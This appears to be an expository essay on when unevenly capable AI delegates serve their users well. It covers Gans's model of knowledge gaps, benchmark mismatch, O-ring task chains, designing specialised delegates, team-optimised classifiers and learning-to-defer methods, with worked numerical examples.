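The owner of the trading firm gained from the second assistant's uneven performance because she could take back the work he did badly. The calculation also assumed that she knew his average performance on her own mix of work, that every mistake did equal harm, and that a mistake on one task did not spoil another. When these assumptions fail, the first assistant can be the better choice, sometimes even if she sorts the work perfectly.

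### Gaps in what an AI knows

In Gans's model of tasks along a line, the correct answer between the scattered points that the AI knows follows a Brownian motion, a random path on which two answers tend to differ more the further apart the tasks are. The AI's best guess for a task in a gap lies on a straight line between the two known answers. If the gap has length *X* and the task is at distance *d* from one end, the expected squared error is

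σ² = *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*.

The error is zero at both ends of the gap, reaches *X*/4 in the middle and averages *X*/6. A longer gap therefore has a larger average error, and it also contains more tasks.

Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose planks rest on pylons. The spans between pylons are alternately 2 and 8 metres long, so an engineer who averages them gets 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 20% of her time on the short spans and 80% on the long ones, so the average span under her feet is 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the walker can't see the pylons and tolerates an average of at most 6 metres, she should stay off the bridge, even though the engineer's average is below her limit. With the same number of pylons spaced evenly, her average would be 5 metres and she could cross.

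Let λ be the number of known points per unit of length, and let CV be the coefficient of variation of the gaps, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. The average error over all tasks is

E[σ²] = (1 + CV²)/(6λ).

On the bridge, CV is 0.6, so the average error is 36% higher than with even spacing. If the points fall completely at random, CV is 1 and the average error is twice as high.

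A user gets 1 − σ²/*q* from the AI on a task and zero without it. Here *q* is the largest error at which the AI is still worth using, so it is low when mistakes are costly or hard to check. A blind user adopts the AI if the average error is no more than *q*. Gans combines coverage and tolerance in a single index, *R* = 3λ*q*, and the condition for blind adoption becomes

*R* ≥ (1 + CV²)/2.

The threshold is 0.5 when the known points are evenly spaced and 1 when they are randomly spaced, so a blind user with a given tolerance needs twice as many points if the spacing is random.

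Adding points everywhere lowers the error but leaves the relative penalty unchanged. If the bridge had twice as many pylons in the same pattern, its spans would be 1 and 4 metres, and the walker would still spend 80% of her time on the longer ones. Closing the largest gaps is more effective. An extra pylon in the middle of every 8-metre span reduces the walker's average from 6.8 to 3.6 metres, while one in the middle of every 2-metre span reduces it only to 6.6. The engineer's average falls to 3.3 metres either way, so a developer whose benchmark counts every gap once has no incentive to close the larger gaps rather than the smaller ones.

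An organisation that relies on such a benchmark may also adopt the AI too early. When the points are random, the benchmark shows half the error that workers encounter, so the organisation could adopt an AI with an average error of up to twice what it can tolerate.

### Knowing where the gaps are

A perfectly calibrated user sees the expected error on each task and uses the AI only where that error is at most *q*. Her average payoff is

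*U*<sub>*C*</sub> = E[max(1 − σ²/*q*, 0)].

Gans defines the cost of blindness as the calibrated user's payoff minus the payoff from using the AI on everything. It equals E[max(σ²/*q* − 1, 0)], the average amount by which errors exceed the user's tolerance. When the points are random and *R* is 1, a blind user only breaks even. Under Gans's formulas, the calibrated user then gets a payoff of about 0.34, compared with 1 for an error-free AI, and uses the AI for about 61% of her tasks.

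The following figures come from the same formulas, for a user with *q* = 1, which corresponds to the walker's 6-metre limit. The first row describes an AI with the same error on every task. That is more uniform than even a bridge with equal spans, because the bridge's planks sag more in the middle.

| Pattern of error | Average error | Payoff from using the AI everywhere | Payoff for a calibrated user |
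|---|---|---|---|
| Same error on every task | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Spans of 5 metres | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Spans of 1.5 and 5.9 metres | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Spans of 2 and 8 metres | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.24 |

The second and fourth rows have the same number of pylons. Irregular spacing lowers the payoff from blind use by 0.30, but a user who can decline the AI altogether loses only 0.17. For the calibrated user, the two bridges are worth almost exactly the same, because her gains on the short spans offset her losses on the long ones. That balance depends on her tolerance. If *q* were 1.5, she would get 0.44 from the even bridge and 0.33 from the uneven one. Even a perfectly informed user may therefore prefer the more regular AI if both have the same coverage.

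The first three rows have the same average error, and the calibrated user does better as the errors become more dispersed. Gans proves that such dispersion raises the value of calibration, which is the gap between the calibrated and blind payoffs. He does not separately state that the calibrated payoff itself rises, but it must rise by the same amount, because the blind payoff depends only on the average error, which hasn't changed. This is the convexity argument again, with errors in place of success rates. But an uneven AI needs more knowledge to achieve the same average. The bridge in the third row has 36% more pylons per metre than the one in the second, and a developer might have used the extra pylons to improve a regular bridge instead.

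Few users start out knowing where an AI is reliable. Gans models a user who tests the AI on various tasks and assumes that similar tasks have similar reliability. If she always tests where she is least certain, her largest remaining uncertainty is eventually at most a constant multiple of γ<sub>*t*</sub>/*t*, where *t* is the number of tests and γ<sub>*t*</sub> is the most that *t* tests could reveal about where the AI is reliable. She can learn quickly if her work follows a few stable templates, but slowly if it is open-ended and each task reveals little about the next.

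She may also stop learning too soon. If an update improves the AI only on tasks unlike any she has tried, and she delegates only tasks she believes are safe, she doesn't benefit. Gans calls this an abstention trap. His analysis assumes that updates never make the AI worse on any task. If they can, a user could also keep delegating work that the AI no longer does well.

### When the work differs from the benchmark

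On the bridge, an average over gaps always makes an uneven AI look better than it is in use. The revised version of the paper has a condition that can go either way. Deployment loss exceeds benchmark loss, writes Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, exactly when an organisation's most-used tasks are those the system handles worst. If a category of task makes up a share *u<sub>k</sub>* of the organisation's work and *b<sub>k</sub>* of the benchmark, and the average loss on it is *ℓ<sub>k</sub>*, the difference is

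deployment loss − benchmark loss = Σ (*u<sub>k</sub>* − *b<sub>k</sub>*)*ℓ<sub>k</sub>*.

Suppose the second assistant's 78% comes from a former employer whose work was half letters and travel and half invoices and contracts. If invoices and contracts make up 70% of the owner's work, he will get only 70% of it right. If letters and travel make up 70%, he will get 86% right. Even if the owner never sorts tasks by type, she should prefer him to the first assistant when letters and travel make up more than 55% of her work. The first assistant gets 80% right whatever the mix, so a former employer's figure for him is a safe guide to how he will perform for her.

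To do this calculation, the owner needs the second assistant's results by type of task and a fair idea of her own mix of tasks. Gans recommends that AI providers report performance by task category so that organisations can reweight the results to match their own tasks. He also considers when an organisation should audit its mix of tasks before committing to a system. An audit is less useful when the candidate systems are uniform, because the mix then has little effect on their performance.

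### When some mistakes cost more

The owner may also face mistakes of very different sizes. Let *e* be the chance of a mistake on a task and *s* the cost of that mistake. The expected loss per task is

E[*es*] = E[*e*]E[*s*] + Cov(*e*, *s*).

The covariance is positive when mistakes are more likely on the tasks where they cost more. Suppose a firm has equal numbers of two kinds of task, and a mistake costs £20 in a letter or travel booking and £180 in an invoice or contract. The first assistant has a 20% error rate on both kinds, so his covariance is zero and his mistakes cost the firm an average of £20 a task. The second assistant makes mistakes on 2% of letters and travel bookings and 42% of invoices and contracts. His average error rate of 22% accounts for £22 a task, and the covariance adds £16, for a total of £38.

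If the costs were reversed, perhaps because the letters go to the firm's largest customers, the covariance would be −£16. The second assistant would then cost the firm only £6 a task, and the owner should choose him without sorting the work.

With the original costs, the first assistant is the better choice even if the tasks are sorted perfectly. If the owner takes back the invoices and contracts and gets 25% of them wrong, the expected loss is £22.70 a task. That is more than with the first assistant, even though the owner and the second assistant together get 86.5% of the work right, because the first assistant is better than the owner at the tasks where mistakes are expensive. With perfect sorting, the first assistant is the better choice whenever a mistake on an invoice or contract costs more than 3.6 times as much as one on a letter or booking.

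The work that comes back to the principal may also take more effort than average. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), which examines the automation of governance reviews, points out that a success rate on routine cases does not show whether the remaining cases take more work. If an AI handles 80% of cases but the other 20% used to take half of the staff's hours, the organisation saves at most half of those hours. The trading firm's owner would make the same mistake if she estimated her effort from the number of contracts she takes back and ignored their length.

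Even when every task has the same stakes, a large error can be disproportionately worse than a small one. Gans represents this by subtracting a further φ(σ²/*q*)² from the user's payoff. A blind user then has to consider both the average error, *m*, and the average of its square, *v*, which is high when some errors are extreme. Suppose provider H has the lower average error but provider L has fewer extreme failures, so that *m<sub>H</sub>* < *m<sub>L</sub>* and *v<sub>H</sub>* > *v<sub>L</sub>*. Blind users prefer H if their tolerance is above

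*q*\* = φ(*v<sub>H</sub>* − *v<sub>L</sub>*)/(*m<sub>L</sub>* − *m<sub>H</sub>*)

and L if it is below. A mass-market product may therefore aim for high average performance, while professional users pay for regularity. H can partly make up for its extreme failures by warning users when an answer is unreliable.

The conflict between average and extreme errors can be narrower than this suggests. In Gans's formulas, an AI with randomly placed knowledge has a lower average error than a perfectly regular one only if it has more than twice as many known points. Once it has about 2.45 times as many, it also has the lower *v*, and every blind user should prefer it. The choice depends on the stakes only when the ratio is between 2 and about 2.45.

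### Chains of tasks

Many tasks are steps in a longer piece of work. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring theory of production, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Its central assumption is that if any step fails, the whole process fails, according to a passage by the economist David Autor quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022). If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that the whole process succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success.

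If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole process succeeds 59.9% of the time. If five steps succeed 100% of the time and five 90%, the average is still 95%, but the process succeeds 59.0% of the time. The process's success rate is the product of the steps' rates, and for a given average, a product is largest when its factors are equal. Unevenness therefore never helps a principal who delegates the whole chain. The loss is small here but grows with the spread. An order that requires one letter and one invoice comes out right 64% of the time with the first assistant and 57% with the second, although their averages differ by only two points.

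The penalty applies even without complete failure. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) extends Kremer's theory to workers with two tasks, and sets each worker's output equal to the square root of the product of the two skills. If we treat the assistants' success rates as skills, the first produces 80 and the second about 75, because the second's excellent letters only partly make up for its poor invoices.

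The uneven delegate can outperform the uniform one if a person takes over its five weak steps. If she is right 95% of the time, the chain succeeds 77.4% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the uniform delegate. She would add nothing to the uniform delegate, because she is no better than it is on any step. The combination would still beat the uniform delegate if she were somewhat less accurate than it, as long as she was right more than 90.25% of the time on the weak steps.

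Making one step in a chain more reliable is worth more when the other steps are more reliable. With five steps at 90%, making one perfect raises the chance of success by 6.6 percentage points, from 59.0% to 65.6%. If the other four are already perfect, the same improvement adds 10 points. A principal who tests one improvement at a time may therefore underestimate what several would achieve together. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that firms may need to automate several tasks at once for automation to be profitable, even when machines improve smoothly.

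Their model also fixes the worker's total time, so when a machine takes over some tasks, she can spend more time on the rest. If the person in the ten-step example used the extra time to raise her accuracy from 95% to 98%, the chain would succeed 90.4% of the time. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the structure of the bottlenecks matters more than how exposed tasks are to automation on average. An uneven delegate can be valuable in a chain if it frees people to work on the steps that limit the result.

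The order of the steps matters too, because work can go wrong when it changes hands. Suppose each handover between the delegate and the person spoils the work 3% of the time. If the five strong steps come first and the five weak ones last, there is one handover and the chain succeeds 75.1% of the time. If strong and weak steps alternate, there are nine handovers and the success rate falls to 58.8%, below the uniform delegate's 59.9%. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies firms that can let AI execute several consecutive steps without interruption. It shows that a firm may do better to leave a mediocre step with the AI than to break the chain, even if a person has the comparative advantage in that step.

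All these figures assume that steps fail independently. If one misunderstanding ruins several steps at once, the whole process succeeds more often than the product of the steps' success rates suggests. In the extreme case, ten steps at 95% always succeed or fail together, so the process succeeds 95% of the time. The uneven delegate can't exceed 90% even then, because its weak steps each fail one time in ten. Overlapping failures therefore improve both delegates' results but can widen the gap between them.

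### Rare failures and rare successes

One failure in a chain can cancel any number of successes, while in other work one success can make up for any number of failures. The sociologist David Jacobs argued in 1981 that positions in an organisation differ in how individual performance affects the organisation's success. James Baron and David Kreps, who write about the economics of personnel, distinguish guardian jobs from star jobs. An airline pilot has a guardian job, because a brilliant flight is worth little more than a competent one and a rare failure is disastrous. A researcher looking for new drugs has a star job, because most attempts fail but one success can be worth a fortune.

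In a star job, unevenness can help even a principal who cannot sort the work. Suppose a drug company gives a researcher ten projects and needs only one to succeed, and his chance of success averages 5% across them. If he has a 5% chance on each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40.1%. It rises to 41.0% if he has a 10% chance on five and none on the rest, and to 50% if he has a 50% chance on one and none on the rest.

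A guardian job reverses the ranking. Suppose a pilot makes one landing of each of ten kinds, and each has a 95% chance of going well. All ten will go well 59.9% of the time. A second pilot who is perfect at nine kinds and has a 50% chance on the tenth also averages 95%, but all ten of her landings will go well only 50% of the time. If the airline knew about her weakness, it could give those landings to someone else. Until then, it would be better off with the first pilot.

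Most jobs contain some tasks of each sort. Huselid, Beatty and Becker (2005) advise companies to put their best employees in strategic positions and good performers in support positions, because no company can afford the best people everywhere. A principal can apply similar reasoning within a single job. The trading firm's owner might ask the second assistant to write to potential customers, because one good letter could bring in years of business, and give the contracts to someone steadier.

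Guardian work also makes it hard to learn where a delegate is weak. A delegate that is 99% reliable completes ten tasks without a failure 90% of the time, and one that is 95% reliable does so 60% of the time, so ten successes in a row do little to distinguish them. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, a principal would need a record of about 3,000 tasks without a failure, which would take years in many organisations.

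Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2023) study a labor market in which workers are about equally productive and employers discover a worker's productivity only by employing him. In guardian jobs, which mainly reveal failures, a small amount of early discrimination grows into a large gap in lifetime earnings, because a worker who has not yet failed looks better every month and his employer has less and less reason to try anyone else. In star jobs, which mainly reveal successes, the disadvantage corrects itself, because a worker who has not yet succeeded looks worse every month, which gives his rivals a chance. A principal who starts with a uniform delegate on guardian work may likewise never find out that an uneven one would have done part of it better.

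## Models and simulations: building a delegate to be uneven on purpose

The trading firm's owner has to work with her two assistants as they are, but the designers of an AI system can make it better at some tasks at the expense of others. They usually aim for the highest average performance. But if users will do some tasks themselves, the system's performance on those tasks is wasted, and the designers may do better to sacrifice it to improve the system on the tasks users delegate.

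### Sixteen cases and two delegates

Greenwood and colleagues model this choice. In their model, the right action in each case is a number, and the loss is the squared difference between that number and the action taken. The number might be the highest price an AI shopping agent should pay for an item. The user knows how much she wants the item and how soon, while the agent has data on the market. Neither has the other's information, so each is unable to tell some cases apart and has to treat them alike.

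In the worked example, sixteen equally likely cases are arranged in a grid. The user can tell the rows apart, and the machine can tell the columns apart.

| User's category | Right action in machine categories 1, 2, 3 and 4 | User's loss | General-purpose delegate's loss | Specialised delegate's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 0, 40, 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0, 8, 40, 0 | 272 | 78 | 14.2 |
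| 3 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 0 | 590 | 1,048.9 |
| 4 | 8, 0, 40, 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| Average | | 204 | 202 | 267.6 |

If the user acts herself, her best choice is the average of the row. In category 1 that is 12, so she is off by 4, 12, 28 and 12, and her mean squared error is 272. In category 3 the right action is always 40, so she makes no error.

A designer who ignores the user would have the machine choose the average of each column, which gives 14, 12, 40 and 10. In category 1 this delegate is off by 6, 12, 0 and 10, for a loss of 70. In category 3 its loss is 590. The user therefore delegates categories 1, 2 and 4 and keeps category 3, and the team's average loss is (70 + 78 + 0 + 70)/4 = 54.5.

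The delegate never handles category 3, yet the 40s in that row pull its actions upwards in three of the four columns. If the designer leaves the row out, the column averages become 5.33, 2.67, 40 and 0. The losses in categories 1, 2 and 4 almost vanish, the loss in category 3 rises to about 1,049, and the user delegates the same three categories as before. The team's loss falls to 5.3, about a tenth of what it was. (Greenwood and colleagues give the losses by category. The averages, the team losses and the figure of 1,049 are derived from their grid.)

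Working alone, the specialised delegate has an average loss of 268, compared with 202 for the general-purpose one. A blind user should choose the general-purpose delegate, which is very slightly better than doing everything herself, and refuse the specialised one. A benchmark covering all sixteen cases would also rank the general-purpose delegate higher, even though a selective user does better with the specialised one. The convexity argument showed that a selective user can gain from unevenness when the average stays the same, but here she gains even though the average is worse.

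The general-purpose delegate is uneven too, and the user also benefits from that. If its loss were 202 in every category, she would still delegate categories 1, 2 and 4, but the team's loss would be 151.5 instead of 54.5.

The specialised delegate is riskier if the user sometimes fails to recognise category 3. Suppose she delegates a share *x* of those cases by mistake. The team's loss is then 5.3 + 262.2*x* with the specialised delegate and 54.5 + 147.5*x* with the general-purpose one. The specialised delegate remains the better choice until *x* reaches about 43%.

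### Which categories to give up

Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best delegate amounts to choosing a set *R* of categories for the machine to retain, and yielding the others to the user. Once the designer has chosen *R*, the best action in each machine category is the average of the right actions over the retained cases. If *f* is the right action and *P* the share of cases, the best set minimises

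Σ<sub>*C* not in *R*</sub> *P*(*C*) Var(*f* | *C*) + Σ<sub>*K*</sub> *P*(*K* ∩ *R*) Var(*f* | *K* ∩ *R*),

where *C* runs over the user's categories and *K* over the machine's. The first sum is the variance along each yielded row, which the user can't see. The second is the variance down each column among the retained rows, which the machine can't see. In the example, yielding category 3 costs nothing, and the variance left in the columns contributes 5.3.

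A category is therefore a good one to leave to the user if the right action hardly varies within it, or if it is so unlike the other categories that handling it would make the machine perform worse on them. The machine's weakness in a category is not a sufficient reason to leave it to the user, who may be even weaker there.

A designer can also specialise too far. If the machine were built only for categories 1 and 4, it would make no errors there, but the user would still delegate category 2 to it. The machine's loss on category 2 would be 32, and the team's loss would be 8 instead of 5.3. With the best delegate, the user delegates exactly the categories the designer built it for.

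### When a general-purpose delegate is best

The simplest version of the model has four equally likely cases. The user sees one yes-or-no feature and the machine sees another. In the user's first category the right actions are 0 and 1, and in her second they are *a* and *b*. With the best possible delegate, the team's loss is

⅛ · min{1, (*a* − *b*)², *a*² + (*b* − 1)²}.

The first term applies if the machine specialises in the second category, the second if it specialises in the first, and the third if it serves both. A machine that serves both has the same loss in each category, so it is a uniform delegate in the strict sense. Working alone, it has half the loss of either specialist.

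The uniform delegate is best for the team when *a*² + (*b* − 1)² is smaller than both 1 and (*a* − *b*)². Suppose *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 1.2. The machine's feature nearly determines the right action in both categories, because 0.1 is close to 0 and 1.2 is close to 1. The user can add little, so the designer has no reason to leave either category to her. The team's loss is 0.006 with the uniform delegate and 0.125 with the better specialist.

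If *a* is 0 and *b* is 10, the machine's feature no longer determines the right action. The uniform delegate chooses 5.5 where the right action may be 1 or 10, and the team's loss is 5.2. With a specialist in the second category, the loss is 0.125. As *b* grows, the loss stays at 0.125 with the specialist but grows without limit with the uniform delegate.

A company that earns money whenever someone uses its product may prefer a delegate that users adopt in every category. Greenwood and colleagues show that such a delegate can be arbitrarily worse for the team than the best one. For example, if *a* is −3 and *b* is 4, the user has a loss of 12.25 in the second category, so she will delegate it to any machine that does even slightly better. A machine that always chooses 0 or 1 makes no errors in the first category and has a loss of 9 in the second, so she delegates both, and the team's loss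 is 4.5. A specialist in the second category would be used half as much but would reduce the team's loss to 0.125.

### Finding the best delegate

With four categories, a designer can try all sixteen possible sets. A user who sees six yes-or-no features has 64 categories, which can be divided between user and machine in about 18 billion billion ways. Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best delegate is NP-hard in general, so unless P equals NP, no method can do it in every setting in time polynomial in the number of possible cases. They prove this by showing that such a method could also find the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to one another, which is a well-known hard problem.

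The problem is much easier in some cases, such as when the right action is the sum of a part the user can see and a part the machine can see, and the two sets of features vary independently. The user's loss is then the same in every category, so the designer can sort the categories by the user's part and consider only runs of neighbouring ones. Suppose the user's part is 0, 1, 2 or 10 with equal probability, and the machine's part has a variance of 5. The best delegate serves the first three categories, and the team's loss is 1.75. With a delegate built for all four, it would be 4.1. Greenwood and colleagues also give a fast method for cases where one party has only a few features that the other lacks, and a quick test of whether a perfect team is possible.

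These methods require the designer to know every case and its right action. A more realistic approach is to release a general-purpose delegate, see where people use it, retrain it for those categories and repeat. Retraining on data from past use can specialize a delegate in this way even if nobody plans it. In the grid of sixteen cases, one round is enough to find the best delegate. The process always stops, because the team's loss never rises and the number of possible sets of categories is finite, but it may stop at a delegate that isn't the best one.

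Greenwood and colleagues give an example with four user categories and two machine categories. People use the first delegate only in category 3. After retraining, they also use it in category 1, and another round of retraining changes nothing. The final delegate chooses 0.3 in the first machine category and 0.85 in the second. The best delegate would serve only category 4, choosing 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The designer never discovers this better delegate because nobody delegated category 4 to an earlier version.

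They also simulated the process on randomly generated problems. The process found a best delegate in 39% of 1,000 samples when each party had one feature, and in 52% when each had six. The rate was lowest, at 26%, when the user had six features and the machine had one, and highest, at 86%, when the user had one and the machine had six. When both parties had many features, the process usually ended close to the best possible loss even if it missed the best delegate. These were mild tests, however, because all the simulated problems belong to the easy family in which the right action is the sum of its two parts.

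### Training a classifier for the team

A user who delegates in this model doesn't look at the machine's choice. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, consider a user who sees a recommendation and a confidence score, then either accepts the recommendation or solves the task herself. A correct decision earns 1 and a mistake costs β. Solving the task takes effort worth λ, and she gets it right with probability *a*, whatever the task. If the confidence score *p* is accurate, accepting is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)β and solving is worth *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ. She should therefore accept when

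*p* ≥ *a* − λ/(1 + β).

In their main experiments, the user never makes a mistake, λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so the threshold is 75% and a task the user solves is worth 0.5. The usual training method rewards a classifier for improving anywhere, including on cases where it will stay below 75% and the user will ignore it. Bansal and colleagues instead trained classifiers directly to maximize the team's expected payoff. In their illustration, the retrained classifier gets one cluster of cases wrong that the more accurate one got right. In exchange, it becomes confident and correct about another cluster that the user previously had to solve.

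They tested the method on two artificial datasets, Scenario1 and Moons, and four real ones covering hospital deaths, reoffending and two kinds of credit risk. The results below are for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and show the change from the most accurate classifier to the one trained for the team. Expected utility depends on the classifier's confidence, while realised utility counts the payoffs from right and wrong decisions.

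| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in expected utility | Change in realised utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario1 (artificial) | −16.5 | +0.102 | +0.061 |
| Moons (artificial) | −2.0 | +0.079 | −0.006 |
| MIMIC-3 (hospital deaths) | −0.4 | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| Recidivism (reoffending) | −17.0 | +0.015 | −0.020 |
| FICO (credit risk) | −24.7 | +0.013 | −0.075 |
| German (credit risk) | −1.5 | 0 | −0.019 |

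The Scenario1 gain of 0.102 comes from the paper's tables. The paper's text reports a rise from 0.524 to 0.606, a gain of 0.082.

With a small neural network in place of logistic regression, expected utility rose on every dataset except German. But realised utility fell on all four real datasets with both kinds of classifier. On FICO, the linear classifier trained for the team was never confident enough for the user to accept its advice, so she solved every task herself and earned 0.5. Measured by expected utility, this was a slight improvement on 0.487, but the team had actually earned 0.575 with the more accurate classifier.

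Bansal and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between the measure a classifier is trained on and the one it is later judged by, a common problem in machine learning. To check whether training had got stuck, they searched exhaustively for the best classifier on versions of the data with only two features, and the mismatch remained.

The formula for expected utility probably contributes to it. The formula scores each accepted recommendation by the classifier's confidence in the true answer. At 80% confidence, a right answer counts as 0.6 instead of 1, and a wrong one as −0.6 instead of −1. If the classifier is calibrated, these scores average 0.36, whereas accepting its recommendations really earns 0.6. Since solving earns 0.5, the formula penalises the classifier for advice worth taking. With these values, that happens whenever its confidence is between 75% and about 85%.

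The experiments therefore support the general idea better than they support this way of training. The gains in expected utility were larger when the user was less accurate. On FICO, the gain was 0.133 if she was right 80% of the time and 0.013 if she was always right. On most datasets the gains shrank as the penalty for mistakes increased, because the threshold rose and she accepted less advice. Bansal and colleagues did not test the classifiers with real users.

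### Keeping the user's trust

A classifier that sacrifices the cases where its user is strong may give her a bad impression of its work in general. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, model a user who follows her own judgment when she feels confident and otherwise takes the AI's advice with some probability. That probability falls as the AI disagrees with her more often on the cases where she is confident. If *D* is the rate of disagreement on those cases, the error rate on the cases where she is unsure is

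*e*<sub>AI</sub> + (*e*<sub>H</sub> − *e*<sub>AI</sub>)*D*,

where *e*<sub>AI</sub> and *e*<sub>H</sub> are the AI's and her own error rates on them.

Suppose a decision-maker errs on 40% of the cases she is unsure about. A specialised AI would err on only 10% of them, but it disagrees with her on half of the cases where she is confident, so she ignores its advice half the time. Her error rate on the unsure cases is then 25%. A more even AI would err on 20% of the unsure cases but disagrees with her on only 10% of the confident ones. She ignores its advice 10% of the time, and her error rate falls to 22%, so the AI that is less accurate on the unsure cases helps her more.

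Amin and colleagues avoid this conflict by training two specialised models. One agrees with the user where she is likely to be confident, and the other is accurate where she is likely to be unsure. A simple rule determines which one advises her. Each specialised model is less accurate overall than a standard model. On an image-recognition test based on data about people's accuracy and confidence, the pair raised team accuracy by up to 9% over the standard model and up to 6% over a single model trained for the team.

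Those results depend on the assumed link between agreement and trust. The agreeable model never improves a decision directly, because a confident user follows her own judgment. It only keeps her listening, by agreeing with her even when she is wrong. The problem is less serious for a delegate whose work the user never reviews, though she may still hear about its failures on tasks she has kept.

### Delegates that flag their weak cases

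So far the user has had to sort the cases. A delegate can do some of the sorting by handing back the cases it expects to handle badly, provided it has no reason to misreport its confidence.

The standard rule for when a classifier should hand back a case comes from C. K. Chow, who studied character recognition in the 1950s. Suppose a mistake carries a penalty of 1 and handing back a case carries a penalty of *c*. The classifier should hand back a case when the probability of its most likely answer is at most 1 − *c*, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out. If *c* is 0.2, it answers only when it is more than 80% sure.

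The owner of the trading firm could tell the second assistant to keep the tasks on which he is more than 75% reliable and return the rest, because she gets 25% of every kind of task wrong. He would then keep the letters and travel and return the invoices and contracts. If he knows his own success rates, he can sort the work perfectly for her.

The rule fails when the owner's accuracy varies, as in the earlier example where she gets 98% of letters and travel right but only 52% of invoices and contracts. Her average is still 75%, so he returns the invoices and contracts even though she is worse at them than he is. Together they get 75% of the work right, instead of the 78% they would get if he kept those tasks.

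Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, therefore replace the fixed penalty for abstaining with the actual loss of whoever takes over the case. They call this learning to defer and prove that Chow's approach is the special case in which that person's loss is constant. In their example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at it, the model should make the prediction even when its confidence is low.

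They tested the idea by training a model to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend and to defer some cases to a decision-maker, simulated by a second model with some extra information. To make the decision-maker inconsistent, they reversed each of its predictions for defendants younger than average with a probability of 30%. This made it less accurate overall than the first model, but using both still gave the best results. The first model learned to defer more cases involving older defendants, for whom the decision-maker was reliable, and fewer involving younger ones. The system's accuracy rose as the model deferred more cases, up to about 40% of them. A model trained with a fixed penalty for deferring did worse at every rate of deferral.

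### Training the classifier and the flag together

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the ideal rule for a system that can either answer a case or pass it to an expert. The system should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best answer. In practice neither probability is known, so the system has to learn from past cases that include the expert's decisions.

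Their method treats deferral as one more possible answer. The model divides a total weight of 1 among the ordinary answers and the option to defer. For each training case, the loss is

−log *s*<sub>*y*</sub> − [expert right] log *s*<sub>defer</sub>,

where *s*<sub>*y*</sub> is the weight on the true answer, *s*<sub>defer</sub> is the weight on deferral, and the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. Let η be the probability of a given answer and *q* the expert's chance of being right. The loss is lowest when that answer has weight η/(1 + *q*) and deferral has weight *q*/(1 + *q*). For example, if the best answer is 70% likely and the expert is right 90% of the time, the weights are 0.37 and 0.47, and the system defers. Since both have the same denominator, choosing the larger weight always reproduces the ideal rule.

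A simpler method is to train the most accurate classifier possible, estimate the expert's accuracy separately, and compare the two. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this would also produce the ideal rule. But a limited model may have to give up accuracy on some cases to gain it on others. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases, one of which the expert always gets right. If a classifier that can only draw a straight line between the answers is trained on both groups, it will compromise between them and fit neither. Joint training lets it give up on the expert's group and fit the other, which is the same choice as yielding category 3.

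In 200 simulated problems of this kind, joint training raised the system's accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the separate method. A second experiment used photographs labelled by crowdworkers, with an "expert" that gave a randomly chosen crowdworker's answer.

| System | Accuracy of the whole system | Share of cases the classifier kept | Accuracy on the cases it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
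| Expert alone | 95.2% | none | – |
| Separate training | 95.1% | 79% | 96.1% |
| Joint training | 96.3% | 52% | 99.2% |

The separately trained system handled far more of the cases itself but was no more accurate than the expert alone. The jointly trained one was about a point better but deferred almost half of the cases to the expert. If the expert's time is expensive, an organisation might reasonably prefer the separate method. Mozannar and Sontag's rule allows for this by adding a penalty to the expert's loss for each deferral.

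*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) recounts a later finding that minimising this kind of loss may not yield a classifier and deferral rule that together make no mistakes, even when such a pair is available. Newer loss functions avoid the problem in some settings. Organisations that cannot retrain their classifier can still add a deferral rule. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), the best rule for a fixed classifier is to defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than a set threshold. Such a rule improves how cases are divided between the classifier and the expert but does not change the classifier's strengths.

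### Experts who tire

Most of these methods assume that the expert's accuracy on a given kind of case stays the same, but people tire and recover. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) found nine image labellers who had passed the official attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. Their system tracks the time and whether the expert got earlier cases right, and it defers less when the expert is likely to be doing badly.

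They tested it on simulated experts whose accuracy followed the ups and downs of three real labellers. Accuracy was higher than with a system that ignored time, rising from 90.4% to 93.7% for the first labeller, from 91.5% to 93.7% for the second and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the third. The gains were similar when they replayed the labellers' actual answers, although 200 answers per person were too few to confirm the smallest gain. They also found gains in detecting hate speech and reading chest X-rays, again with simulated experts.

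Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of a session. Removing all feedback on the expert's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. But the system learns how the expert is doing only from the cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired expert, it may not detect that she has recovered. Gans's users likewise miss an AI's improvement after they stop delegating to it. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check how the expert is doing.

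### Information that the delegate lacks

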